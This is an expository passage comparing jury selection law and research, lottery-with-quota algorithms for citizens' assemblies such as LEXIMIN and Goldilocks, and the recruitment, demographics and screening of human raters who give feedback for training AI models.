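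Questioning may also change the people who go through it. Zeisel and Diamond seated a second shadow jury, chosen at random from people who had watched the questioning but had not been questioned individually. Of these 109 people, 80% voted to convict, compared with 64% of the 223 who had been questioned individually. Perhaps personal questions make jurors take the burden of proof more seriously. The difference probably wasn't due to the unquestioned group knowing that their votes would not count, because the people the lawyers had struck knew this too, and 66% of them voted to convict, close to the 61% of real jurors.

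*Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025), a more recent study, suggests that lawyers do learn something from questioning, at least about the group as a whole. It examined jury trials in a large Florida county between January 2015 and September 2017, comparing those in which a lawyer used every available strike with those in which the lawyer stopped one short. A lawyer who runs out probably wanted to remove more people, and so probably drew a less favourable group. Black defendants whose lawyers ran out were about 19 percentage points more likely to be convicted than those whose lawyers stopped one short. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of trials were otherwise alike, and lawyers might use more strikes when the evidence against their client is strong. However, the result held up when the researchers adjusted for the evidence, the lawyers' experience and the defendant's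 record.

Background facts are poor predictors of how an individual juror will vote. Steven Penrod's 1990 study of 367 mock jurors and four cases found that 21 measures of background and attitude together explained between 5% and 16% of the variation in verdicts. The evidence usually matters more. *Jury Decision Making*, a review of the research, describes a survey of about 3,500 trials in which the judge agreed with the jury's verdict 78% of the time.

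### Death-qualified juries

An attitude closely tied to the case can predict a juror's vote better than age or occupation does. The clearest example comes from trials in which the prosecution seeks the death penalty. Most of these juries decide both whether the defendant is guilty and, if so, whether to impose a death sentence. The judge removes for cause anyone whose opposition to the death penalty would interfere with sentencing, which also keeps that person from deciding guilt. Lawyers call the remaining jury **death-qualified**.

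The trial judge in *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968) removed 47 prospective jurors because of their views on the death penalty, though only five had said outright that they would never vote for it. The Supreme Court overturned Witherspoon's death sentence, holding that a state may not remove people merely for having general objections to the death penalty or scruples about it. The Court let his conviction stand because there was too little evidence that juries without such people are more likely to find defendants guilty. Under *Wainwright v. Witt* (1985), a judge may remove someone whose views would "prevent or substantially impair" their work as a juror.

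Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984) then looked for the missing evidence by showing 288 adults a film of a re-enacted murder trial. Before any discussion, roughly three-quarters of the 258 people who could have served on a death-qualified jury voted to convict, compared with just over half of those a judge would have excluded, though there were only 30 of them.

In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the majority doubted the quality of such studies but assumed for the sake of argument that death-qualified juries were somewhat more likely to convict, and still upheld the practice. They said that the fair cross-section rule applies to pools and venires, not to the jury itself, and that people who merely share an opinion are not a distinctive group. They also reasoned that each remaining juror could be impartial, and saw no constitutional problem in the mix of jurors. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected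 in dissent that the practice gave the prosecution a jury more inclined to convict and removed a disproportionate number of Black people, who oppose the death penalty more often.

The effect of such removals depends on how the group makes decisions. Suppose 10% of the people in a pool would be excluded, and half of them would vote to convict, compared with 75% of everyone else. Removing them raises the share of guilty votes in the pool only from 72.5% to 75%. But 72% of randomly drawn juries of 12 would have included at least one of them, and one juror can prevent a unanimous verdict. If a data company removed raters who held a similar minority view, the average rating would also move only slightly. Because the raters don't deliberate, the removed people would have had no chance to persuade the others, and the developer would mostly see that average.

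### Strikes based on race and sex

When lawyers know little about potential jurors, they may rely on race. DeCamp and DeCamp studied 2,542 potential jurors in Mississippi in *It's Still About Race*. According to McMurdie and colleagues, they found that prosecutors were about 4.5 times as likely to strike a Black person as a white person. In North Carolina death-penalty trials, prosecutors struck 52.6% of eligible Black jurors and 25.7% of other eligible jurors. In Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2019, prosecutors disproportionately struck Black and American Indian people, while defence lawyers disproportionately struck white people.

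Opposing strikes can cancel out. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009), a later study to which Diamond contributed, found that each side's strikes in 277 civil trials followed race but left the overall make-up of the juries unchanged. Minority representation depended much more on jury size. However, individuals are still removed because of their race even when strikes cancel out, and strikes may not cancel out in a criminal trial if one side has more of them or uses them better.

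The Supreme Court addressed such strikes in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). The prosecutor had struck all four Black people in the venire, and an all-white jury had convicted James Batson, who was Black. The justices held that a prosecutor may not strike people because of their race, and set out three steps for deciding whether one has:

1. The defendant points to facts that suggest discrimination, such as a pattern of strikes.
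2. The prosecutor gives a race-neutral reason for the strike.
3. The judge decides whether the strike was intentional discrimination.

Later decisions let either side object and removed the requirement that the defendant and the struck juror be of the same race. *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994) extended the rule to sex. In that paternity case, the state had used nine of its ten strikes on men, and the jury was all women.

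The second step is easy to pass, because the lawyer's reason need not be persuasive or even plausible. At the third step, the judge must decide whether the lawyer, a courtroom colleague, is lying or perhaps unaware of their own motive. According to McMurdie and colleagues, more than 100 defendants in Tennessee had raised *Batson* claims by 2010, and no conviction had been overturned as a result. In one Texas case, prosecutors struck 10 of the 11 qualified Black members of the venire. The defendant won after 17 years of litigation involving 23 judges, 16 of whom had found no violation.

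*Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) shows how much evidence it can take to prove that a prosecutor struck jurors because of their race. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, who is Black, six times for the murder of four people in a furniture store, with the same lead prosecutor each time. In the five trials with records of jurors' race, the state tried to strike 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors it could have struck, including five of six at the sixth trial. At that trial, prosecutors asked the five Black people they struck a total of 145 questions, and the 11 white people who became jurors a total of 12. The uneven questioning mattered because the more a person says, the more material a lawyer has for a neutral-sounding reason to remove them. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by seven votes to two.

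Disputes of this kind continue. In April 2026 Texas executed James Broadnax, a Black man convicted of robbing and murdering two men. According to the commentary *Why a landmark Supreme Court ruling has failed to keep racial bias* (2026), the prosecutor at his trial moved to strike all seven Black people in the jury pool and had a spreadsheet with only the Black jurors' names in bold. The judge reinstated one of them, and the final jury had 11 white members and one Black member.

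### Limiting peremptory challenges

Marshall predicted in *Batson* that only abolishing peremptory strikes would end discrimination in their use. Some states have instead made discriminatory strikes easier to contest. Washington's General Rule 37, which the state's Supreme Court adopted in 2018, removes the need to prove intent. The judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer "could view" race or ethnicity as a factor in it. The rule also presumes that some common reasons for strikes are invalid, including a juror's distrust of the police. If a lawyer gives a juror's demeanour as the reason, someone else must have noticed it.

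California's AB 3070, passed in 2020, uses a slightly stricter test. The judge must find a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would view a protected characteristic as a factor. The law covers sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, national origin and religion as well as race. It took effect for criminal trials in January 2022 and for civil trials in January 2026.

Washington's rule has made appeals more effective. Its appellate courts reversed one peremptory challenge between 1995 and 2017, and at least eight in the first few years under the new rule. In a student thesis, Mestre (2023) found that minority representation on juries appeared to increase, but minority conviction rates did not fall significantly more than in a comparison county. Critics complain that judges now have to guess jurors' race from their names and appearance.

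### Abolishing them

English law once gave some defendants 35 peremptory challenges. Parliament reduced the number over the centuries and abolished the challenges in 1988, after complaints that defendants standing trial together had pooled their challenges to shape the jury. The prosecution kept a restricted power to ask jurors to "stand by", which in practice usually removes them.

Canada also abolished peremptory challenges in 2019. The year before, a jury in Saskatchewan had acquitted Gerald Stanley, a white farmer, over the death of Colten Boushie, a young Cree man, after Stanley's lawyers used their challenges on people who appeared to be Indigenous. Pardeep Chouhan, whose jury selection was due to begin the day the change took effect, argued that the change violated his right to a fair trial. Some groups representing minorities supported him, because minority defendants had used the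 challenges to obtain more diverse juries. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the abolition in *R. v. Chouhan*. Several judges stressed that random selection, challenges for cause and the trial judge's power to set people aside still protected defendants.

In January 2022, Arizona became the first US state to abolish peremptory challenges. It also changed its rules for questioning jurors. Judges must give lawyers enough time to question jurors if the lawyers ask for it, and the rules encourage questionnaires written for the particular case. Official comments advise judges not to rehabilitate jurors by prompting them to say that they can be neutral. The first results come from Maricopa County, which has more than 60% of the state's population. The earlier figures in the table are from 2019 or from 2018 and 2019 combined.

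| Maricopa County | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal juries that could not agree | 27 of 409 | 13 of 195 |
| Average time to select a jury | 0.72 days | 0.78 days |
| Average length of a criminal trial | 7.0 days | 7.2 days |
| Prospective jurors needed for each juror seated | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Jury verdicts of guilty, by charge | 82% | 79% |

Juries also became somewhat more diverse. McMurdie and colleagues report that the number of people of color on criminal juries rose by 6% and Hispanic jurors by 15%. On civil juries, people of color increased by 15% but Hispanic jurors fell by 4%. The study compares periods before and after the pandemic, with no other county as a control, and Arizona raised jurors' pay in September 2022. McMurdie, an appeals judge, had co-written the petition for abolition. The figures are fairly good evidence that trials did not become much slower, but weaker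 evidence that abolition caused the gain in diversity.

Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, compared Maricopa County, where peremptory challenges had ended, with New Mexico, which kept them. Before the change, juries in Maricopa County were about 8 percentage points more likely to convict Hispanic defendants than other defendants. Afterwards, they were about 6 points less likely to do so. Relative to New Mexico, the gap shifted by about 13 points, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Trials decided by a judge alone showed no such shift, as one would expect if juries were the cause.

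That is a large effect for a modest change in who sat on juries. Halper and Kashner had no data on jurors and inferred defendants' ethnicity from their surnames, so they could not show how the effect came about. The jurors may have differed in ways other than ethnicity. Longer questioning and the end of routine rehabilitation may also have contributed, since both took effect at the same time.

The main objection to abolishing peremptory challenges is that biased jurors will insist they are fair and keep their seats. The American Society of Trial Consultants' *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* argues that there are better ways to deal with discriminatory strikes, though the society's members earn their living partly by advising on jury selection. Arizona's stable rate of hung juries does not rule out biased juries, because jurors who share a bias can easily agree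 on a verdict. *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*, a 2025 survey of 195 people, found that judges mostly liked the greater efficiency, while trial lawyers regretted losing control over selection.

Abolition may also not help minority defendants everywhere. Harawa (2025), in *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives*, argues that it is not necessarily a win for racial justice, because racism adapts to new rules. Kostyshak and Sukhatme suggest that giving both sides more strikes could help Black defendants, by making verdicts depend less on who happens to be drawn. Their Florida results show that drawing a hostile group is harmful, but not that extra strikes would solve the problem, since the prosecutor would also get more. There may be an unavoidable trade-off between removing extreme jurors and representing minorities. Moro and Van der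 Linden (2021), in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*, compared two ways of using strikes in a mathematical model. Letting lawyers see everyone before striking anyone removed extreme jurors more effectively than presenting people one at a time, but it left minorities worse represented when the two groups' views were polarised.

Arizona legislators tried to bring back four strikes per side in civil trials. The bill's supporters said the ban on strikes had increased the risk of biased juries. A lobbyist for lawyers who represent injured people told the Arizona Capitol Times that insurers wanted strikes back because "they were losing a lot of cases" (*Republican legislators want to reinstate the ability to eliminate jurors*, 2025). The Arizona House passed the bill 33 to 27 in April 2025 (Arizona Senate, 2025), but the bill died that June.

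## Lotteries with quotas for citizens' assemblies

Courts try to make the jury pool mirror the community, then leave the make-up of each jury to chance and the lawyers. The organisers of a citizens' assembly make the panel itself mirror the public on traits such as age, sex and education. They choose its members by lottery (sortition), drawing twice and applying quotas for these traits in the second draw.

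### From invitations to a panel

The organisers first invite thousands of people at random. Those who want to take part answer questions about themselves and join a pool of volunteers. A second draw picks the panel from this pool, subject to quotas that set the minimum and maximum number of members from a given group. A panel of 40, for example, might need between 19 and 21 women.

The first draw requires a way to reach the whole population. French organisers have dialled random telephone numbers. In Germany, municipalities keep the population registers, so organisers must first decide which towns to draw from. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers algorithms for choosing the towns and tests them on data from the national citizens' assembly on nutrition.

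Typically, only 2% to 5% of people invited to a citizens' assembly accept, according to Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, so 1,000 letters bring in 20 to 50 volunteers. US state courts that use two mailings get about 322 available jurors from 1,000 names, mainly because jury service is compulsory, so many of those jurors would rather not serve. Assembly volunteers are people who like the idea and can spare the time. College graduates, for instance, are usually overrepresented among them.

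Quotas can correct for groups accepting invitations at different rates. In an invented example, half the adults in a city are graduates, and the organisers write to 2,000 graduates and 2,000 non-graduates. If 4% of the graduates and 1% of the non-graduates accept, the pool contains 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates. A plain draw of 10 people from this pool would select eight graduates on average, and five of each group only about 2% of the time. The organisers therefore require five of each. The inclusion probability, or chance of being selected for the panel, is then 5/80 (6.25%) for each graduate in the pool and 5/20 (25%) for each non-graduate.

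The second draw cancels the unequal response to the first, even though it looks unfair to the graduates. Five of the 2,000 graduates who received a letter end up on the panel, as do five of the 2,000 non-graduates. However, the five non-graduates come from the 1% who said yes, and the quota doesn't make them typical of the 99% who didn't. The blog Equality by Lot similarly objected in 2021 that quotas only "supposedly" compensate for an unrepresentative group of volunteers.

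### Why overlapping quotas are hard to meet

With one quota category, the organisers can hold a separate draw in each group. Real assemblies have several categories, and every volunteer counts towards all of them at once. Suppose the panel of 10 must also include five people under 40 and five who are 40 or over, and the pool looks like this:

| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 30 | 50 |
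| Non-graduates | 2 | 18 |

If the panel has three young graduates, it must also have two older graduates to make five graduates, two young non-graduates to make five young people, and three older non-graduates. It needs at least three young graduates because the pool has too few young non-graduates to fill the remaining places for young people. The two quotas therefore restrict who can serve together, although neither is set for young non-graduates specifically.

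About 17 trillion groups of 10 can be drawn from 100 people, and roughly 14 billion of them meet both quotas here. The ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied had between four and eight quota categories and up to 1,727 volunteers. Even deciding whether any panel meets the quotas is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

Older selection programs added people one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used one such program, which Flanigan and colleagues call LEGACY. It usually found a panel that met the quotas, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen, and some had almost none.

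### How LEXIMIN chooses a lottery

Flanigan and colleagues first choose a lottery, which is a list of valid panels with a probability attached to each, and then draw a panel from it. A volunteer's inclusion probability is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, searches for the lottery that makes the lowest inclusion probability as high as possible. Among lotteries that tie on this, it picks the one with the highest second-lowest probability, and so on.

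In the small case, the 50 older graduates have the lowest chance, since both their traits are common among the volunteers. LEXIMIN gives them two seats, the most the quotas allow, so each has a 4% chance. That determines the other seats, so each young graduate has a 10% chance, each older non-graduate has about 17%, and the two young non-graduates are certain to serve.

No computer can list every valid panel for a large assembly, but a fairly short list is always enough to produce the best possible inclusion probabilities. LEXIMIN builds such a list step by step:

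1. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas.
2. It calculates the fairest lottery over the panels on the list.
3. It searches for a further valid panel that would improve the lottery most. If it finds one, it adds the panel to the list and returns to step 2.
4. When no panel can improve the lottery, the lottery is provably the fairest, and the program draws one panel from it.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY on data from the ten assemblies, which six organisations ran in Europe and North America. The table shows five of them. The average chance is the panel size divided by the number of volunteers. The LEGACY figures are upper bounds estimated from repeated runs.

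| Organiser | Volunteers | Panel | Average chance | Lowest chance with LEGACY | Lowest chance with LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |

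Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance of selection that LEXIMIN gave any volunteer was between 26% and 65% of the average chance. In the median assembly, LEGACY gave 46% of volunteers a smaller chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone. LEXIMIN took between one second and 67 minutes to run on a laptop.

The volunteers who had very low chances of selection under LEGACY were mostly those with several overrepresented traits. Even if such people volunteer more readily, that can't give them their fair share of places. In the median assembly, the unluckiest volunteer's chance under LEGACY was less than a hundredth of the average. People like them would have to volunteer at more than 100 times the average rate to make up the difference, which is impossible when the average is 2% to 5%.

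By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) later applied it to AI raters in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. LEXIMIN is fair only to volunteers, since people who never answered the invitation letter have no chance of being selected.

### False answers

Organisers rely on what volunteers report about themselves, and under LEXIMIN some lies can greatly increase a volunteer's chance of selection. Suppose one of the 50 older graduates in the small case claims to be a non-graduate under 40. The pool now appears to have three young non-graduates, and the fairest lottery puts all three on every panel. The lie raises this person's chance from 4% to 100%. The panel also represents the public somewhat less well, because it has one fewer non-graduate than its records show.

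Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, describe LEXIMIN as "highly manipulable" because it raises the lowest chances of selection without regard to how high the highest become. Anyone who can guess which traits are scarce can therefore improve their own chance by claiming them. Making the highest chance as low as possible would counter this, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all.

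Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks. It chooses the lottery that minimises

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance.

The first term grows if somebody's chance is far above average, and the second grows if somebody's is far below it. Another option is to give every valid panel the same probability, as de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, recommend. That is equivalent to drawing 10 names from a hat, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw passes, though their program gets there much faster. Applied to the small case, the three methods give these chances:

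| Volunteer | LEXIMIN | Goldilocks | Every valid panel equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate under 40 | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| Graduate 40 or over | 4% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Non-graduate under 40 | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Non-graduate 40 or over | 17% | 22% | 21% |
| Older graduate posing as a young non-graduate | 100% | 40% | 50% |

Lying still raises a person's chance of selection under all three, because the pool has so few young non-graduates. Baharav and Flanigan prove that this gain shrinks as the pool grows, provided the pool contains enough people with each combination of traits. If c people lie in a pool of n, Goldilocks limits the increase in any one liar's chance to roughly the order of √c/n. They also found that, on real data, Goldilocks came close to the highest achievable minimum chance and the lowest achievable maximum chance at the same time.

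Real pools often don't meet that condition. De Azevedo and Gölz compared the methods on 47 assemblies and found that the highest chance given to any volunteer averaged 97.5% with LEXIMIN, 95.8% with Goldilocks and 90.9% when every valid panel was equally likely. The median was 100.0% with every method. When a quota can be met only by including one particular person, no lottery can lower that person's chance of selection. The organisers would need to recruit more people like that person, loosen the quota or check volunteers' answers, which is easier for age than for political opinions.

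### Dropouts

A panel that meets every quota on the day of the draw may no longer meet them when it convenes, often months later. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined dropout in three US and 22 Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at higher rates, which can bring back some of the imbalance that the quotas removed. When illness, a cancelled babysitter or an extra shift gets in the way, people with less money find it harder to come anyway.

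Organisers usually keep alternates ready, and must choose them before they know who will drop out. Some select a duplicate panel. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out, simulate 300 sets of dropouts, and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. When they assumed these estimates were correct, a group of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as the entire remaining pool.

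The method did less well on the actual dropouts in the three US assemblies. It seemed to perform best in one, but in the other two, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did better, apparently because the estimated dropout probabilities were poor. The data came from only a few assemblies, and organisers hadn't collected them for this purpose.

This method also selects alternates by calculation instead of by lot, which may favour people who are less likely to drop out. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026) instead look for a way to choose the original panel so that it will still be representative after some members leave.

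### Drawing the panel in public

Few members of the public could check LEXIMIN's calculations, so an organiser could pick a friendly panel and claim the algorithm chose it. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped an organisation called of by for* hold a lottery that people could watch. They converted LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, with repeats allowed. Lottery machines then drew three digits live to select the panel. Each volunteer could see how many panels included them and work out their chance of being selected, which was 5% for someone on 50 panels.

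The conversion requires rounding, since every panel on the list must be equally likely. In Michigan this made no meaningful difference to fairness, and Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) later developed rounding methods that are guaranteed to change the inclusion probabilities only slightly. A lottery over all valid panels is harder to display. De Azevedo and Gölz calculate that for a pool of 1,000, a list of 10,000 randomly drawn panels would, with 99% confidence, keep everyone's chance within 2.5 percentage points of its true value, which is a wide margin for a volunteer whose true chance is 3%.

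A live draw proves only that nobody picked the final panel by hand, because the organisers settle the invitations and quotas beforehand. They could influence the result considerably just by deciding which traits to count.

### Which traits deserve a quota

Most assemblies set quotas for demographic traits, and some also set them for political opinion. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) reports two conjoint experiments in the United Kingdom that tested which traits people care about. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented profiles whose traits vary at random, so researchers can measure how much each trait affects the choice.

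Respondents saw profiles of two possible assembly members at a time and chose the one who would better represent them. Every profile gave the person's gender, age group, type of area, ethnicity, disability status, education and region. In the first survey, 1,151 people made five choices for a general assembly and five for a climate assembly. Profiles for the general assembly also gave the person's political party, while those for the climate assembly gave their concern about climate change instead. In the second survey, 576 people made ten choices for a climate assembly, and the profiles included both party and climate concern.

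Party mattered most for the general assembly, and climate concern mattered most for the climate assembly when party was hidden. When the profiles showed both, party came first and climate concern second, ahead of every demographic trait. Demographics still affected choices. For the general assembly, respondents aged 16 to 29 were 21 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate from another age group. Women were 12 points less likely to choose a candidate of a different gender, and men 5 points. One respondent rejected the idea of matching people by background: "I couldn't care less about my representative's background".

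The experiments concern individual candidates, so they don't establish how people would judge a complete panel. Someone might want a representative who shares their politics and also want the assembly to include disabled people. The traits shown also didn't fully explain people's choices. The best statistical model predicted between 71% and 78% of the choices made by people whose answers weren't used to fit it, compared with 50% for guessing. When the second survey asked what else would help, the most common suggestions were qualities such as listening and openness, which organisers couldn't easily put in a quota.

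Kalayci and colleagues then tested whether quotas for some traits would also balance a trait that had no quota. They treated the 1,151 respondents as a pool of volunteers and drew 250 panels of 40 under each of four rules, using LEXIMIN whenever there were quotas. They measured the error in climate concern as the share of members who would have to be replaced for the panel to match the pool.

| Rule for drawing the panel | Average error | Equivalent in seats, out of 40 |
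|---|---|---|
| Random draw without quotas | 9.4% | 3.8 |
| Quotas for seven demographic traits | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| The same, plus party | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| The same, plus party and climate concern | 3.5% | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did no better than chance, and party quotas barely helped because party was only weakly correlated with climate concern in this pool (0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1). Only 15% of Reform UK supporters were very concerned, compared with 45% of Labour supporters, but another 45% of Labour supporters were fairly concerned, so the number of Labour supporters on a panel only partly predicts its opinion on climate. The same pattern held for panels of 20 to 80 people and for tighter and looser quotas.

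For this result, Kalayci and colleagues compared the panels with the pool they came from, so a plain random draw was already unbiased and could differ from the pool only by chance. They did not test whether demographic quotas can correct for a pool that differs from the public, which is the main reason assemblies use quotas.

### What quotas balance and what chance balances

If everyone drawn took part, a random draw from the whole population would match that population on average for every trait, including traits that nobody had thought to measure. Any one panel would still differ from the population by chance. Quotas remove that error for the traits they cover, while other traits still depend on the draw.

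Volunteering changes the comparison, because panels drawn at random from a skewed pool are skewed on average too. Suppose that 60% of the city's graduates, 40% of its non-graduates, and 50% of the city as a whole are very concerned about the climate. If the volunteers are typical of their groups, 56% of the earlier pool of 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates is very concerned. A quota of five graduates and five non-graduates then brings the expected figure for the panel back to 50%.

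Now suppose that concerned people are keener to join a climate assembly, so that 70% of the graduate volunteers and 55% of the non-graduate volunteers are very concerned. Across the whole pool, 67% are very concerned. The education quota reduces this share to 62.5%, still far above the city's 50%, because most of the bias comes from differences between people with the same education. A quota for climate concern would correct the share, but it requires the organisers to know how concerned the public is and to trust what volunteers tell them, and it would not correct for other traits that affect who volunteers. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) instead proposes estimating how likely different kinds of people are to volunteer and giving the reluctant kinds a greater chance in the second draw, though this also depends on measured traits.

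A panel can contain the right number of women and the right number of young people but few young women. Adding quotas for such combinations soon becomes impractical, because the seven demographic traits in the British surveys produce 38,880 possible combinations, far too many for a panel of 40. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that organisers can set quotas for a few combinations, such as gender with race, but not for all of them.

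Representation on the remaining traits is therefore left to chance, which works better when the lottery covers many different panels. LEXIMIN's short list of panels is a weakness here. De Azevedo and Gölz took data from real assemblies, removed one quota category at a time, and calculated the probability that a panel would still meet the removed quotas. In a fair number of cases, LEXIMIN's probability was exactly zero because no panel on its list met them. Making every valid panel equally likely avoided this, but gave the volunteers least likely to be chosen an average chance of 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN.

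A combined method aims for LEXIMIN's inclusion probabilities while spreading the lottery over as many panels as possible, and it largely achieves both. In the assemblies where de Azevedo and Gölz could run it, its panels contained about 10% more distinct combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's and were more likely to meet the missing quotas. However, the method is slow, and it finished within the time limit for only 48 of the 86 assemblies they tried.

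## How AI companies recruit and screen raters

AI developers recruit raters from people who have already offered to work, then test them and keep the ones whose work they trust. The organisers of a citizens' assembly instead invite people at random from a list of residents.

### Routes into the work

Developers recruit raters in several ways. On open crowd platforms such as Mechanical Turk, clients post small paid tasks and set the qualifications for taking them. Research panels such as Prolific do much the same for academic studies. Managed contractors work through a data company, which recruits, trains and supervises them for the client. Expert marketplaces match clients with people who have a particular degree or profession.

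*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers that used human feedback to steer language models. Almost all of the 50 papers it examined on training large language models relied on crowdworkers from sources such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI. In at least 13 papers, the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as writing example prompts or evaluating answers.

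Researchers can work with raters entirely through a data company. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training safer models, used 70 full-time crowdworkers who had no direct contact with the researchers. A company called AIJet assigned the work, trained the workers and passed on their questions. Other projects mix staff and contractors. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models that six Polish research institutions built with government funding. About 40% of the raters were the project's own researchers and trained specialists, and the rest came through a contractor chosen by competitive bidding.

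Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) describes a market for expertise as well as labour. Some companies specialise in medical images or legal data, and Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns, lets people sign up and offer whatever expertise they have. Cost is probably one reason for the move towards specialists. Models can make ordinary comparisons cheaply, so developers have most reason to pay people for work that models do badly. This differs from jury selection, in which courts do not require expertise.

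### A few people, many judgments

In most of the papers that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model, and some did far more than others. Five people supplied half the data for WebGPT, an OpenAI model from 2021 that searched the web to answer questions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper, reports that roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data.

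Anthropic's researchers collected about 162,000 comparisons. If the same 20 people supplied 80% of them throughout, each made an average of about 6,500, or 4% of the total. A juror has one of twelve votes in a single case, whereas a rater who liked long answers would bring that preference to about 4% of the data that shaped every answer the model gave.

A lottery could produce a rater pool that mirrors the public, but a few raters may still supply most of the data when people can do as many tasks as they like. To prevent this, a developer would also have to cap each person's share of the data.

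Kirk and colleagues describe the early raters as overwhelmingly English-speaking Americans aged 25 to 34. This description fits Anthropic's raters better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's researchers used only workers in the United States because others seemed to do worse in spot checks, though they did not study the difference systematically. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes a team of about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and nearly 90% had a degree.

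### The workforce in 2025

The more recent figures come from an interested party, Scale AI, which paid the consultancy Oxford Economics to survey raters on Outlier in October 2025. The consultancy emailed a random selection of Outlier's US raters and analysed 914 replies. It also estimated that data annotation of all kinds, including work for self-driving cars and medical imaging, gave about 200,000 people in the United States a way to earn money in 2024, in addition to 9,000 full-time jobs.

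Of those surveyed, 58% were women. About two-thirds were White, 14% Asian, 13% Black and 9% Hispanic. The largest difference from other workers was in education: 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 42% of the US workforce. People without one were 58% of the workforce but only 16% of the raters. Courts assessing a jury pool would describe that as an absolute disparity of 42 percentage points and a comparative disparity of 72%, almost the same as the gap for women in *Duren v. Missouri*. The gap matters if a client wants to know what the public finds offensive, but not if the client wants someone to check biology answers.

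More than half of the raters worked less than 20 hours a week, and 9% worked 40 hours or more. If everyone worked the midpoint of their reported range of hours, and those in the top range worked 45, the busiest 23% did about 45% of the work. Work was spread much more evenly than in the early datasets, although a few people could still dominate any single project.

Income attracted 94% of the raters, and 87% used it for rising living costs or regular bills. Only 23% had a full-time job elsewhere. The survey report gives no pay rates. In the experiment described in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), researchers paid people $35 an hour to judge arguments between AI models, so two hours of work paid more than a day of federal jury service.

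Outsiders can learn little about who rates for a particular company. Kirk and colleagues found solid documentation of raters in only nine of the 50 papers, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 papers. Developers often keep the data private too. Kocoń and colleagues report that the makers of popular downloadable models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma, typically withhold, for legal or competitive reasons, the examples they used to teach the models to follow instructions.

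### Entry tests and known answers

Screening often begins with a person's record on the platform. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), researchers who needed people to judge AI answers accepted only workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more. Applicants then took a test of ten examples on which four people had all agreed, with any that were too easy left out. To pass, they had to match the in-house raters more than 85% of the time, which meant at least nine of the ten. The researchers also read the reasons applicants gave, and chose 29 people from 1,000 applicants.

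Kocoń and colleagues describe in unusual detail how applicants were screened. Seventy people applied to the outside contractor's team. They rated sample answers, corrected faulty ones, wrote better ones and explained their low ratings. Those who passed joined the in-house raters in a trial round of 100 examples with answers already supplied by experts. Each rater received a report on their mistakes and discussed the guidelines in a group. Only raters whose agreement with the experts reached a set threshold could start the real work.

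Senior raters then checked each batch. Unexplained ratings, many skipped items or inconsistent judgments on similar prompts could trigger a review. A rater who gave a doubtful rating first received feedback or a request for an explanation, which is closer to a hearing than a simple cut-off would be.

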